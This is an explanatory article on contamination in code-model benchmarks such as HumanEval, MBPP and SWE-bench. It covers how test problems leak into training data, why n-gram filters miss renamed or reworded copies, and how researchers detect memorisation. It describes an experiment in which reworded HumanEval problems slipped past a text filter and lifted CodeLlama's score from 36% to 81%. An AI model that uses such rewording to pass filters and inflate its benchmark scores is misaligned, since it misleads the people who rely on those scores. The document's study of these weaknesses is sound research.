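# Testing code models on newly written programming assignments instead of public benchmarks such as HumanEval

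## What does HumanEval measure, and why were its problems written by hand?

Code models are language models that write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary English. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatically checked answers. The best known benchmark for code is HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in July 2021. Anyone can download the problems and their solutions. Developers train models on huge collections of text and code from the internet, so a model released after HumanEval may have had the answers in its training data, and its score may reflect memory instead of programming skill. One remedy is for people to write new problems and grade the answers in the same automatic way, which is how HumanEval itself began.

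### From a prompt to a pass or a fail

In each HumanEval problem, the model has to complete a single function, a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. It receives the function's signature (the line that gives its name and inputs) and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, often with an example or two. OpenAI's dataset card for HumanEval illustrates the format with a toy problem. The prompt is `def return1():`, the reference solution (the correct answer) is `return 1`, and the test calls the function and checks that the result equals 1.

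The real problems require more than this, though sometimes only a little more. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark along with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The paper shows three of the problems, each with the probability that the largest Codex model would solve it in one attempt. The probability was 0.9 for adding 1 to every number in a list and 0.17 for summing the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The third prompt contains a working function that scrambles a string by rotating its characters in groups of three, and the model must write the function that unscrambles it. The probability for this problem was 0.005.

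A unit test is a small program that runs the submitted code on a given input and checks the result. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem, and an answer counts only if it passes them all. These tests are called hidden because they do not appear in the model's prompt, but anyone can read them on the web. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) listed the public test cases among the benchmark's known weaknesses. Because nobody knows beforehand what a generated program will do, Chen and colleagues ran the answers in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a harmful program cannot reach the host computer or the network. OpenAI's grading software, *human-eval*, records each run as passed, timed out or failed.

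Chen and colleagues chose to run the generated code, whereas most earlier evaluations compared its text with a reference solution, using measures of overlap such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation. But many different programs can do the same job, and they found that incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

A faulty program can still pass if none of the tests exposes the fault. HumanEval+, a later version, therefore adds about 764 tests to each problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which used it for its experiments. The extra tests make the results more reliable, but the functions are still small. The problems cover language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, at about the level of an easy programming interview. They are all in Python, and none covers the design of larger systems, security or readable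 style.

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* introduced a second benchmark, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), also in the summer of 2021. It consists of 974 Python tasks that crowd workers wrote at a beginning programmer's level. Each task has three tests, which the prompt includes.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. The usual score, pass@k, allows for this: it is the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests, averaged over the problems. The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts and see whether any of them works, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues made a larger number of attempts, n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

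pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 are correct. Since 7 of the 10 attempts fail, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k = 8 or more, the estimate is exactly 1, because with only 7 failures any 8 attempts must include a success.

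Chen and colleagues showed that estimates are too low on average if they treat the observed pass rate as the model's true success rate p, as in calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 from a rate of 0.3. The gap does not quite close even when n is more than five times k. Their own formula avoids this bias by averaging over every possible selection of k attempts from the n. Each selection consists of k independent tries, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected share of selections in which every try fails is also (1 − p)^k. They used 200 attempts per problem, which makes 32,800 program runs for one model.

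The scores at release were these, in per cent, with each model's size in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it; M for million, B for billion):

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 6.4 | 11.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 11.6 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| Codex 300M | 13.2 | 20.4 | 36.3 |
| Codex 12B | 28.8 | 46.8 | 72.3 |

GPT-Neo and GPT-J were openly available models whose training data included some code. GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of the time, solved none of the problems. (For 100 attempts by the largest Codex the paper's abstract gives 70.2% where its table of results has 72.3%.)

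The pass@100 scores in the last column rely on the benchmark's tests to identify a correct program among 100 attempts. A programmer who asks for a function usually has no such tests. Codex-S, a version with extra training on self-contained functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. Choosing among 100 attempts with the tests raised this to 77.5%, while choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability raised it only to 44.5%.

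### The answers already on GitHub

Chen and colleagues trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python files, filtered from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They said they wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because a collection that large contains solutions to many existing exercises, which would have made a good score on those exercises hard to interpret. They pointed out that more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and that those problems made up part of APPS, a benchmark another group had recently proposed.

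This difficulty is called contamination. It occurs when test problems, their solutions or close equivalents are in the data used to train or select a model. Selection matters because a developer may train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best benchmark score. Timing also protected the first HumanEval results. OpenAI collected Codex's training files in May 2020, more than a year before HumanEval appeared. That month is the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing published entered its training data.

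Writing a problem by hand avoids copying an existing one, but someone else may have had the same idea. Chen and colleagues conceded that their method did not guarantee novelty. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) reports a search of several models' training data for code resembling HumanEval's reference solutions. The strictest setting still flagged 12.2% of the problems for two models, Pythia and CodeGen-NL. Both were trained on the Pile, a text collection from 2020, before HumanEval was public, so the matches are presumably code that other programmers had written for the same small tasks.

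### Memorising a solution and learning a technique

Contamination means that the training data contains test problems or their solutions. It does not always lead to memorisation, in which a model reproduces a solution it saw in training instead of working one out. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of copies of an example in the training data and the length of the passage in the prompt. A model may retain little of a solution that occurs once among billions of lines.

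A word-for-word match between a model's output and its training data does not prove memorisation. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) gave the example of a training text containing the problem "2 to the power of 100" and its answer. A model that later prints those 31 digits may be repeating the text, or it may be able to do the arithmetic. The ambiguity is worse for code because, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, correct programs share idioms, library calls and standard algorithms. A test should not penalise a model for picking these up from examples, since people learn to program in much the same way.

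In the cases in between, it is hard to say whether a model has cheated. For example, its training data might contain a hundred versions of "reverse a string", and a benchmark might then ask for a function to reverse a string. The model writes the usual Python answer, which is one short expression, `s[::-1]`.

The data are contaminated because they contain close equivalents of the test problem. This is called soft contamination, which means training on problems that are equivalent to test problems but worded or coded differently. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training example as equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. The imaginary case is ordinary by that standard, since they found at least one equivalent in the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for every MBPP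 problem they checked. For instance, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution uses a stack, and the training data had a function for the same task that calls itself on each inner list.

It is less clear whether the model has memorised anything. To measure this, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model, a larger one that has learned the general patterns of such text from much more data. They count as unintended memorisation only the information about an example that the trained model contains and the reference model does not. If the trained model gives the example probability p and the reference model gives it q, the amount in bits is log₂ max(p, q) − log₂ q. In an invented example, if the reference model gives `s[::-1]` a probability of 1/4 and the trained model gives it 1/2, the difference is only 1 bit. If one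 of the hundred versions carries an odd comment, to which the reference model gives a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the trained model 1/4, the difference is 38 bits. This measure therefore treats the expression itself as general knowledge and counts only the peculiarities of a particular copy as memorised.

Zhang and colleagues test behaviour instead, changing one element of a task's logic and checking whether the model's program changes with it. For example, the changed task might require a function that reverses the order of the words in a sentence but leaves each word intact. A model that has learned the technique should be able to write it. If its function reverses the whole sentence letter by letter, the model has probably reproduced a familiar answer, though Zhang and colleagues stress that such a failure does not establish what was in the training data. In *Learned or Memorized?* (2026),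 Djiré, Barr and colleagues make small changes to the prompt, hypothesising that performance collapses abruptly on memorised material but declines gradually where the model really understands the task. None of these methods yields a sharp boundary between memorisation and learning, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, found no agreed boundary in the research.

Passing "reverse a string" is good evidence that a model can reverse strings. It is much weaker evidence that the model can solve problems that didn't appear in many versions in its training data, which is what most readers of a benchmark score want to know.

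### Publication

Writing the problems by hand could protect HumanEval only until the problems were public. OpenAI released them, with solutions and tests, so that other groups could measure their own models. It published them on GitHub, which had also supplied Codex's training data. In the dataset card, OpenAI said the problems were handwritten to keep them out of training sets, but warned that future copies of GitHub would probably include them.

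According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), about 25% of HumanEval appeared in the training data for GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than two years after the benchmark. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the full set and 65.58% when OpenAI excluded the affected problems, which suggests that the copies added little to the score. However, OpenAI could exclude only the problems its check detected. The check looked for matching stretches of 50 characters. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried that method on the equivalents of MBPP problems they had found in Olmo 3's data, it caught 0.27% of them.

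## How do test problems get into a model's training data?

HumanEval is small, so anyone testing a model with it can easily keep a copy in their own repository. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for each HumanEval prompt and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the entire dataset.

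These are counts of copies on GitHub, not of the copies any particular model trained on. But model developers get much of their training code from GitHub, partly because examples written to order are expensive. Matton and colleagues say a single one can cost dozens of dollars. A developer who collects public repositories in bulk will pick up copies of HumanEval unless a filter removes them, so taking down OpenAI's original file would now make little difference.

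Even careful developers can miss exact copies of test problems. The Olmo 3 team publishes its training data and filters it against benchmarks. Yet Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for one of the model's last training stages. The team had reported a ZebraLogic score for Olmo 3, and has since corrected the error.

### Training data written by other models

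Developers also train models on synthetic data, which other models write. Typically, one model writes solutions and unit tests for a list of programming tasks, and the developer keeps the solutions that pass. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes 259 million synthesised programming tasks.

A model that has seen HumanEval may reproduce its problems with slight changes when a developer asks it for training exercises. An early example is Code Alpaca, a set of 20,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it contains reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems, or 12.8% of the benchmark. For instance, HumanEval's `sum_to_n` function adds the numbers from 1 to n, and Code Alpaca's `sum_all_nums` function does the same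 with a loop.

That match could easily be a coincidence, but others are too close for that. For *WizardCoder*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to make the Code Alpaca tasks harder, for example by adding a requirement or replacing a common requirement with a rarer one. Repeating this gave them about 78,000 examples. Matton and colleagues examined evol-instruct, a popular dataset of the same type with 110,000 examples. One HumanEval problem, `make_a_pile`, describes a pile of stones in which each level has the next odd or even number of stones. Evol-instruct contains a function with the same name and the same story, plus one extra input, so the HumanEval text must have entered the process at some point.

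Matton and colleagues then tested how such data affect scores. They fine-tuned a model from their company, Cohere, by training it further on a chosen set of examples. When they added evol-instruct to that set, the HumanEval score rose by 9% and the MBPP score by 2%. The score on LBPP, a set of new Python problems they had commissioned, did not change.

We would expect this result if evol-instruct mostly taught the model HumanEval. But the LBPP problems are also harder, and extra practice on easy exercises may not help with them. Matton and colleagues leave open whether the benchmark leaked into the synthetic data or whether the data just cover most of the small problems a person would think to set. The check used only one model and one dataset, so it can't separate these explanations.

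### Prompts that evaluators send in

A problem can also leak when someone uses it as a test. To evaluate a model that runs only on its developer's servers, a researcher has to send the problems there, and the developer may keep them.

In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) estimated how much test material researchers had sent to OpenAI while evaluating its models. They reviewed 212 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. The API terms ruled this out from March 2023. These 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets, and more than half of the datasets leaked almost completely.

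Most of this material tests language skills, and the review's breakdown by task lists only one programming dataset. No one outside OpenAI knows whether the company trained on any of it. The review shows that it could have, and explains that such material is hard to filter out because researchers wrap the problems in instructions, shorten them or deliberately alter them.

Matton and colleagues describe how a developer could then take a sample of real user requests, pay people to write good answers and train the next model on the result. If the sample includes benchmark problems, the new model learns them along with correct solutions, even if the evaluator sent only the problems. As evidence, they gave a commercial model the beginnings of HumanEval prompts. One broke off just after introducing a function that checks whether a string is "happy". The model added that a happy string must have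 at least three letters and that any three in a row must all differ. Nobody could guess that definition from the beginning of the prompt, so the model had evidently seen the problem, but it could just as well have seen it in one of the many copies on GitHub.

For newly written assignments this route matters more than the others, because it is open even if the authors never publish anything.

### Choosing the version with the best score

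A benchmark can influence a model without being in its training data. If developers keep the version of a model with the highest HumanEval score, they have used HumanEval to build the model, so the score is no longer an independent measurement. Matton and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result.

Suppose that ten versions of a model would each solve 70% of all HumanEval-style problems. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each version's score has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will be about 75.5% on average, even though all ten versions are equally good. In practice the gain would be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to fail on the same problems.

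Scores change a good deal during training. The largest *K2-Horizon* model scored 85.8%, 92.0%, 87.6% and 93.8% on MBPP after four successive stages. A developer who judged the models by MBPP alone would prefer the second-stage model to the third-stage model, even though the third-stage model did better on a set of competition mathematics problems.

The usual precaution is to make such choices with a separate set of problems. Luo and colleagues did this when deciding how many rounds of harder tasks to add to their training data. They tested the model on a development set after each round and stopped when its performance fell. If they had used HumanEval instead, the benchmark would have influenced their training data even if none of its problems appeared there.

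Matton and colleagues point out that some models rank noticeably higher on HumanEval and MBPP than on LBPP. Selecting models by benchmark score would produce this pattern, but so would training on copies of the problems, so it is not known how much selection alone contributes. Selection can be defended on the grounds that HumanEval has become a development set and the real test is how the model serves its users. Matton and colleagues answer that a development set is only useful if it resembles the actual use.

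### Why filters miss copies

Developers know about these problems and try to remove test material before training, nearly all of them by matching text. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or symbols, and a 13-gram filter discards any training document that shares 13 in a row with a test problem. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a large collection of industrial source code, calls this the standard procedure for code models. Spiesberger and colleagues looked up the published filtering methods of nine model releases. Every method the developers named compares text, and the n-gram methods use an n between 10 and 20. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions comparing meaning, and it gives no details.

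Text matching works poorly on code, because the names in a program are arbitrary. Here are two invented functions that count the vowels in a string:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    for ch in text:
        if ch in "aeiou":
            total += 1
    return total
```

```python
def vowel_number(s):
    n = 0
    for c in s:
        if c in "aeiou":
            n += 1
    return n
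```

The two functions differ only in their names. But they never share more than three symbols in a row, ignoring line breaks (for example, `+= 1 return`), so a 13-gram filter that looks for the first function would let the second through.

A better filter could ignore the names, but it would still miss `sum(c in "aeiou" for c in s)`, which does the same job without a counter, or a translation into another programming language. Spiesberger and colleagues ran a copied-code detector on the equivalents of MBPP problems they had found, and it removed 0.21% of them. Together, all the methods they tried removed 0.57% of the MBPP equivalents and 10.87% of the Codeforces equivalents.

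A stricter filter wrongly discards more files that don't contain copied solutions. *CIDR* discarded every file that shared 13 symbols in a row with a benchmark solution, which removed 907 of 404,720 files. A single task accounted for 380 of these because its PHP solution contains a common way of splitting a list. Most of the discarded files were ordinary code that happened to look like a solution.

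Test problems that filters miss can greatly raise a model's score. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems until a text filter no longer detected them, then trained Meta's CodeLlama on the result. The larger of the two versions they tested rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on the original problems, while GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0%. Training the larger version on solutions translated into C instead raised its score only to 48.2%.

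### Equivalent problems in the training data of Olmo 3

Yang and colleagues reworded the test problems on purpose, so their experiment shows the effect reworded problems can have, but not how many get into training data by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues examined that question in their February 2026 study of soft contamination.

The researchers took a 1% sample of the text from Olmo 3's main training and all the data from the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions. This came to about 260 gigabytes in total. They turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar content. For each test problem, they picked candidates from among the passages with the closest embeddings, usually 100 from each of five datasets. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each candidate was equivalent to the test problem, and a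 stronger model rechecked the pairs Gemini had accepted.

This search found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. The researchers checked the first judge against their own labels for 190 pairs. It had missed a fair number of true equivalents, so they regard their figures as lower bounds, but it had also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not equivalent. With hundreds of candidates per problem, that error rate could produce a few false matches for almost any problem, although the second check should have removed many of them. This is less of a concern for MBPP, because the closest candidates alone gave a match for 90% of its problems, compared with only 28% for Codeforces.

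Few of the equivalents were direct copies. Among the classified MBPP pairs, 2.2% were nearly word for word and 19.3% were paraphrases, while in 42.9% the problems were stated differently but solved by the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its match in the training data asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second.

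To see what equivalents do to scores, they wrote new ones for half of the MBPP problems, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them and tested it on both halves. They used HumanEval as a control, a related benchmark that they had not trained on. These were the results, in per cent:

| Fine-tuned on | MBPP, half trained on | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
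| Equivalents | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, not equivalent | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on exact copies helped mainly with the problems copied. Training on equivalents helped about as much with the other half of the problems as with the half they were based on, and it raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the MBPP gains from equivalents could partly be chance.

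The same experiment on two sets of reasoning puzzles gave mixed results. On murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark, equivalents raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. On ZebraLogic they hardly helped, and one kind of equivalent lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 examples in real training data are equivalent to any given MBPP problem. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four equivalents for each of 125 murder mysteries. On 125 other mysteries, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the equivalents.

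This is the best evidence so far that accidental contamination can matter, but it has weaknesses. It applies a rate measured on code to detective stories. The equivalents made up 5% of the examples, which is a large share for one kind of puzzle. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without equivalents got worse towards the end of training.

Spiesberger and colleagues infer that part of the progress on benchmarks is "shallow generalization", meaning that a model improves on a whole benchmark, including problems whose equivalents it never saw, but not on related benchmarks. They do not conclude that the progress is illusory. Their evidence for shallow generalization comes mostly from the murder mysteries, where the control was so hard that Olmo 3 did little better than guessing. In the only experiment with code, the gain carried over to the related benchmark, but MBPP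 and HumanEval are much alike, and the experiment included no harder or longer programming tasks.

### A flaw in the test or ordinary learning?

One MBPP problem asks for the volume of a sphere. Spiesberger and colleagues found an equivalent, a short C function that applies the school formula (incorrectly, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1). It would be odd to accuse a model of cheating for having seen this formula before.

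Di, Huang and Zhang (*TRACER*, 2026) built this intuition into a tool that searches training data for contamination. It grades the overlap between two tasks, from identical function to shared logic, then drops every pair in which either task is trivial, such as computing an average. They argue that such tasks occur in so many tutorials and textbooks that finding one in both the training data and a benchmark need not mean a leak. This step removed 18.6% of the flagged pairs. The finding that all of MBPP is contaminated therefore depends on how contamination is defined, since MBPP consists largely of beginners' tasks.

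Spiesberger and colleagues describe a broader version of this argument as a fundamental objection to their own project. Developers may want to include every common task in the training data, and if the resulting models are useful, how far they generalise may not matter in practice. Matton and colleagues similarly say that once the training data cover nearly all short interview-style problems, it makes no difference whether the model memorises or generalises.

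Yang and colleagues, by contrast, count reworded test problems as contamination because they distort the score, regardless of what the model has learned from them. They are less sure about problems that differ only in their numbers, and call for more debate. Spiesberger and colleagues appeal to the basic assumption that a score on separate test data estimates performance on problems the model has not seen. They think developers who stop keeping training and test data separate should say so.

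The two sides disagree more about what the score is for than about what the models do. A high MBPP score is good evidence that a model can write routine functions, such as one that reverses a string, but poor evidence that it can solve unusual problems. Soft contamination is therefore a flaw in the test only for someone who wants to know about unusual problems.

Even newly written problems can have equivalents in the training data. If a lecturer sets "count the vowels in a string" tomorrow, the training data almost certainly contains versions of it already.

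## How can one tell whether a model has seen a problem before?

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually have to work out from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a test problem. The four main methods are to search the training data if it is public, compare scores on problems published before and after the training cutoff, prompt the model for details it could produce only if it had seen the problem, and measure how much its answers overlap with the reference solutions.

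### Searching the training data

The 12.2% figure for HumanEval given earlier comes from a search of this kind. For *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Martin Riddell, Ansong Ni and Arman Cohan of Yale University searched two public collections, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions. The Stack is a collection of openly licensed source code on which the StarCoderBase models were trained.

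They compared the code in two ways. First, they moved a window the length of the reference solution through the files, one character at a time. At each position they calculated the edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and converted it into a score that is 100 for identical texts. Second, they compared the 500 closest passages for each problem with the solution using Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses. Dolos turns a program into a syntax tree, which represents its structure without the names its author chose. The final score was the higher of the two scores.

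Each comparison catches copies that the other misses. In one file, someone had turned most of the solution to an MBPP problem into a comment, which is text that the computer ignores when running a program. This copy scored 0 with Dolos and 91 with edit distance. In another file, code for checking that all the numbers in a list differ appeared under other names in a function about graphs. This copy scored 93 with Dolos but only 79 with edit distance.

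Riddell and colleagues counted a problem as seen if its solution had a similarity score of 100 against the training data. This was true of 20 HumanEval problems (12.2%) in the Pile and 31 (18.9%) in the Stack, even though the Stack had already been through a text filter for HumanEval and MBPP. The largest StarCoderBase model solved 30.5% of HumanEval overall, 64.5% of the 31 problems seen in the Stack, and 22.6% of the rest.

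Short, easy solutions are also the most likely to occur in other people's code, so models may do well on the matched problems because they are easy. The matches include `return x + y` and `return len(string)`, which a competent model can write whether or not it has seen the problem. To check this, Riddell and colleagues looked at how models trained on one collection did on the problems found in the other. On MBPP, CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of the problems found in the Stack, compared with 19.6% of all the problems. If the problems found in the Stack were simply easy, it should have done well on them too.

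HumanEval doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because 16 of the 20 problems found in the Pile were also in the Stack, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. StarCoderBase solved 20 of the 31 problems found in the Stack and 16 of the 20 found in the Pile. It must therefore have solved at least 12 (75%) of the 16 problems found in both, and between 4 and 8 (27% to 53%) of the 15 found only in the Stack. Since the Pile predates HumanEval, the problems found in both are common small tasks, and their easiness probably explains much of the drop from 30.5% to 22.6%.

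A perfect score can also be a false match, because Dolos ignores many details of the code. One HumanEval problem asks for the product of the last digits of two numbers, and its solution is `abs(a % 10) * abs(b % 10)`. The search matched it with `abs(fa - f0) < abs(fb - f0)`, which compares two differences. A genuine match also doesn't mean that the model can use what it saw. One MBPP problem asks for the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on, and its solution occurred at least ten times in the Stack. StarCoderBase still got it wrong by adding up every number below n.

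The search also misses some matches. Riddell and colleagues looked for one solution per problem, so they would have missed a different program that does the same job. They would also have missed a Java version in a part of the Stack they didn't search, or a renamed copy that was too far down the first list to be passed to Dolos. Running Dolos on everything was impractical. They estimated that it would take 520,000 processor hours for MBPP and the Stack's Python files alone. Developing better detectors also requires known cases, and Di and colleagues have labelled 540 pairs of benchmark and training tasks by hand for this purpose.

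### Comparing problems from before and after the cutoff

Even if the training data is secret, a problem's date can help show whether a model has seen it. A model can't have seen a problem written after its training data was collected, so a much better score on older problems of the same kind suggests that it saw some of them. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

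Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) studied this systematically in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before September 2021, the training cutoff for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 1,378 from after it. Each model wrote one program per problem, and the researchers recorded the share of test cases each program passed.

A lower score on the newer problems could just mean that Codeforces had become harder. So Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public repositories on GitHub. If a model had trained on copies of the problems, it should do better on those with more copies, but only if they were older than the cutoff. They estimated the effect with a regression that also took account of each problem's official difficulty rating:

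| Model | Effect of GitHub copies, before cutoff | Effect of GitHub copies, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

These are odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The odds are the chance of passing a test divided by the chance of failing it, and a ratio of 1 means no effect. A ratio of 1.045 means that the odds rise by 4.5% for each unit on a logarithmic scale of copies. If GPT-4 passed half the tests for a problem, an increase of one unit would raise that share to about 51%, and an increase of five units would raise it to about 55%.

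The effect is small, but for GPT-4 it is clearly present before the cutoff and absent after it, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. The evidence for GPT-3.5-Turbo is weaker because its two intervals overlap. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo's later training may have included more of the newer problems. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after the cutoff.

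The same study covered Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The models had to give only the final answer. For the older puzzles, GPT-4's odds of a correct answer rose by 47.8% per unit of GitHub copies. Neither model solved any of the 70 or so newer ones. This suggests that the models had seen the older puzzles, but with no successes on the newer ones, the more careful part of the method, relating success to the number of copies, can't be applied to them.

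Memorization alone doesn't explain some of the results. When the researchers gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title, the number of copies made no difference. When they asked for the labels that Codeforces attaches to a problem, such as "graphs", the models did worse on problems with more copies. The problems themselves may also have changed, since the typical input in a publicly listed test was 18 characters long before the cutoff and 38 after it.

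Researchers can apply the method routinely if a benchmark records the date of every problem, as Jain, Han and colleagues did in *LiveCodeBench* (2024). They collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all of them on LeetCode and AtCoder. Researchers can test a new model using only the problems from after its cutoff, then compare that score with its score on the older problems to see whether it had an advantage on them.

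The most striking case was a 33-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September 2023, the month DeepSeek released its models. With only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, scores vary somewhat by chance, but not by this much. GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no such drop, so the problems had not simply become harder. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems were fairly stable over the same period. The most likely explanation is that the model's training data contained LeetCode problems but few or none from AtCoder.

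This comparison works only for problems that appear over a long period. HumanEval's problems all came out on the same day, so they can't be split into older and newer ones. Developers also don't always publish a training cutoff. When they didn't, Jain and colleagues used the model's release date, which is safe for choosing new problems but makes it less clear when a drop in performance should appear.

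A steady score isn't proof of innocence either, because the date rules out copies of the problem itself but not soft contamination.

### Asking for details the model could only remember

Another approach is to ask the model about a problem while leaving out the information it would need to work out the answer. This works best if the problem contains many arbitrary details. Researchers have often used it on SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of mined tasks, which are tasks taken from existing code and its history. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a fault or a missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The reference solution, known as the gold patch, is the change that the project's own programmers made. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks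 that software engineers checked for OpenAI in 2024.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. No model got above 53% on tasks from projects outside SWE-bench, even though those projects included NumPy and pandas, which are so popular that the models had surely seen their code as well.

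But a model can name the right file without having seen the fix. If an issue reports a problem with the class `RidgeClassifierCV` in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, anyone who knows the library has a good idea where to look. Liang and colleagues therefore reported separate results for issues that contained no file paths or import statements. The comparison with other popular projects also helps, but the two sets of tasks may differ in how clearly they are described. SWE-bench Verified excludes tasks with vague descriptions, and a clear description makes the right file easier to guess. This could account for part of the gap between 76% and 53%.

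Their second test is less open to this objection. They deleted the functions that the gold patch had changed and asked the model to write them again without giving it their names or inputs. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also appeared in the real code (tokens are the words and symbols a model reads and writes). The share reached 35% on SWE-bench and at most 18% on other benchmarks. It was as high on SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified selection, so clearer descriptions can't explain the higher share on SWE-bench.

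*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more persistent kind of questioning. OpenAI had become suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible because their hidden tests required things that the issues didn't mention. One task required a new parameter called `edit_only` in the web framework Django. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and said that the tests would probably check it.

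OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every SWE-bench Verified task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the issue, the gold patch and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal something about the task that the other model hadn't been told, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer in its questions, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

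The published examples, one for each model, are not equally convincing. Gemini received only the ID number of a Django task. It reproduced details it could not have deduced from that number: the description of the bug, which concerned user names ending in a line break, and the corrected pattern in both places, with the right line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received part of the issue for another Django task, which said that the program shouldn't query the database when the user name is missing. It answered with the same new condition as the gold patch, which also covers a missing password. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition too early in the function, where it would reject users of any site that passes the login name under a different label, such as an email address. Since the issue text already contained half of the condition, this example looks more like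 partial memory combined with reasoning.

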